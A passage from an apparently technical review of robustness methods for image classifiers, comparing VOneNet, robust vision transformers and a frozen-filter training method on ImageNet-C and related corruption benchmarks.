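The rerun did not test the adversarial claims, so its results do not contradict them. The Gabor-layer results show that a defence against deliberate attacks does not necessarily help with ordinary corruption. The VOneNet results suggest at most a small benefit under a 90-epoch recipe.

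VOneNet's random variation is also hard to classify as architecture or recipe, because adding noise inside a network during training is a known way to improve robustness. The 2024 paper on pre-cortical vision removes this component when it adapts VOneNet to smaller images. Comparing VOneNet with and without this component on ImageNet-C would help show how much of any gain comes from the filters.

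### Transformers designed for robustness

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, the earlier paper on RVT, and Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the fully attentional network FAN, make broader claims about transformer components. The published RVT result combines those components with a special training recipe. Ngnawé and colleagues list RVT-B*, the starred version of the largest RVT model, with 82.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 46.8, and note that it uses its own augmentation. They credit the result to the RVT paper, so this is not an independent retest either.

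EfficientNet-B8, a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters, shows how much a training recipe could contribute to a score like that. With its baseline recipe, it had an mCE of 60.8, 14 points worse than RVT-B*. Without any change to the network's design, Robustmix lowered this to 49.8, and Robustmix with RandAugment lowered it to 44.8, two points better than RVT-B*. Ngnawé and colleagues had removed the RandAugment operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. The two networks may differ in input size and computation, so the comparison doesn't establish which architecture is more robust.

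The argument for FAN relies partly on the idea that self-attention itself improves robustness. That idea became less convincing when Wang and colleagues matched DeiT-S's robustness without using self-attention. The benefit of large patches, however, held up in all four of their designs. A direct test of RVT or FAN would use the same augmentation to train the network with its special components, the network without them, and a ConvNeXt of similar size.

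### A method retested under a stronger recipe

*Suppress and Diversify* tests whether its own method still works when the rest of the training improves. Like VOneNet, the method fixes the first layer of the network, but it uses filters that the network has learned:

1. During the first five epochs, it compares the filters' responses to clean images with their responses to altered ones, and saves the set that combines stable responses with later training.
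2. It keeps the half of those filters that respond most consistently.
3. It replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the filters it kept.
4. It freezes the whole layer and trains the rest of the network as usual.

The final network has the same structure and size as before, so this is more a training method than an architectural one. The table shows the change it caused under each recipe. A negative change is an improvement for mCE but a loss for clean accuracy.

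| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | −1.2 | −4.3 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| ResNet-50, stronger | −1.2 | −5.0 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| ResNeXt-50, basic | −1.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50, stronger | −2.4 | −2.5 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| MobileNetV2, basic | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| MobileNetV2, stronger | +0.4 | −7.6 | −3.7 | −5.0 |

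The gain on ImageNet-C held up under the stronger recipe in all three networks and even grew. For ResNet-50, the stronger recipe alone lowered mCE by 10.2 points, and adding the method lowered it by another 5.0. In the seed tests, all eight ResNet-18 runs beat the plain network's 32.9% on ImageNet-C, and their average of 35.4% is higher than the 34.8% that the paper uses in several of its other comparisons. There is no sign that a lucky seed was picked, although the paper reports only one figure for the plain network.

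Results on the two newer benchmarks narrow the claim. ResNet-50 gained only about a quarter as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. ResNeXt-50 became slightly worse on both newer benchmarks under both recipes, and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy under the stronger recipe.

Overlap with the test may be one reason, because the main experiments find stable filters by changing the contrast of images and adding noise, as some ImageNet-C corruptions do. On ResNet-50 with the stronger recipe, the method lowered the corruption error by 10 to 11 points for each of the three types of noise and by 26 points for pixelation. These four types account for about four-fifths of the total gain. Error on contrast fell by only 0.4 points, so the overlap does not explain everything. Error rose by 2.4 to 3.8 points on snow, fog and brightness.
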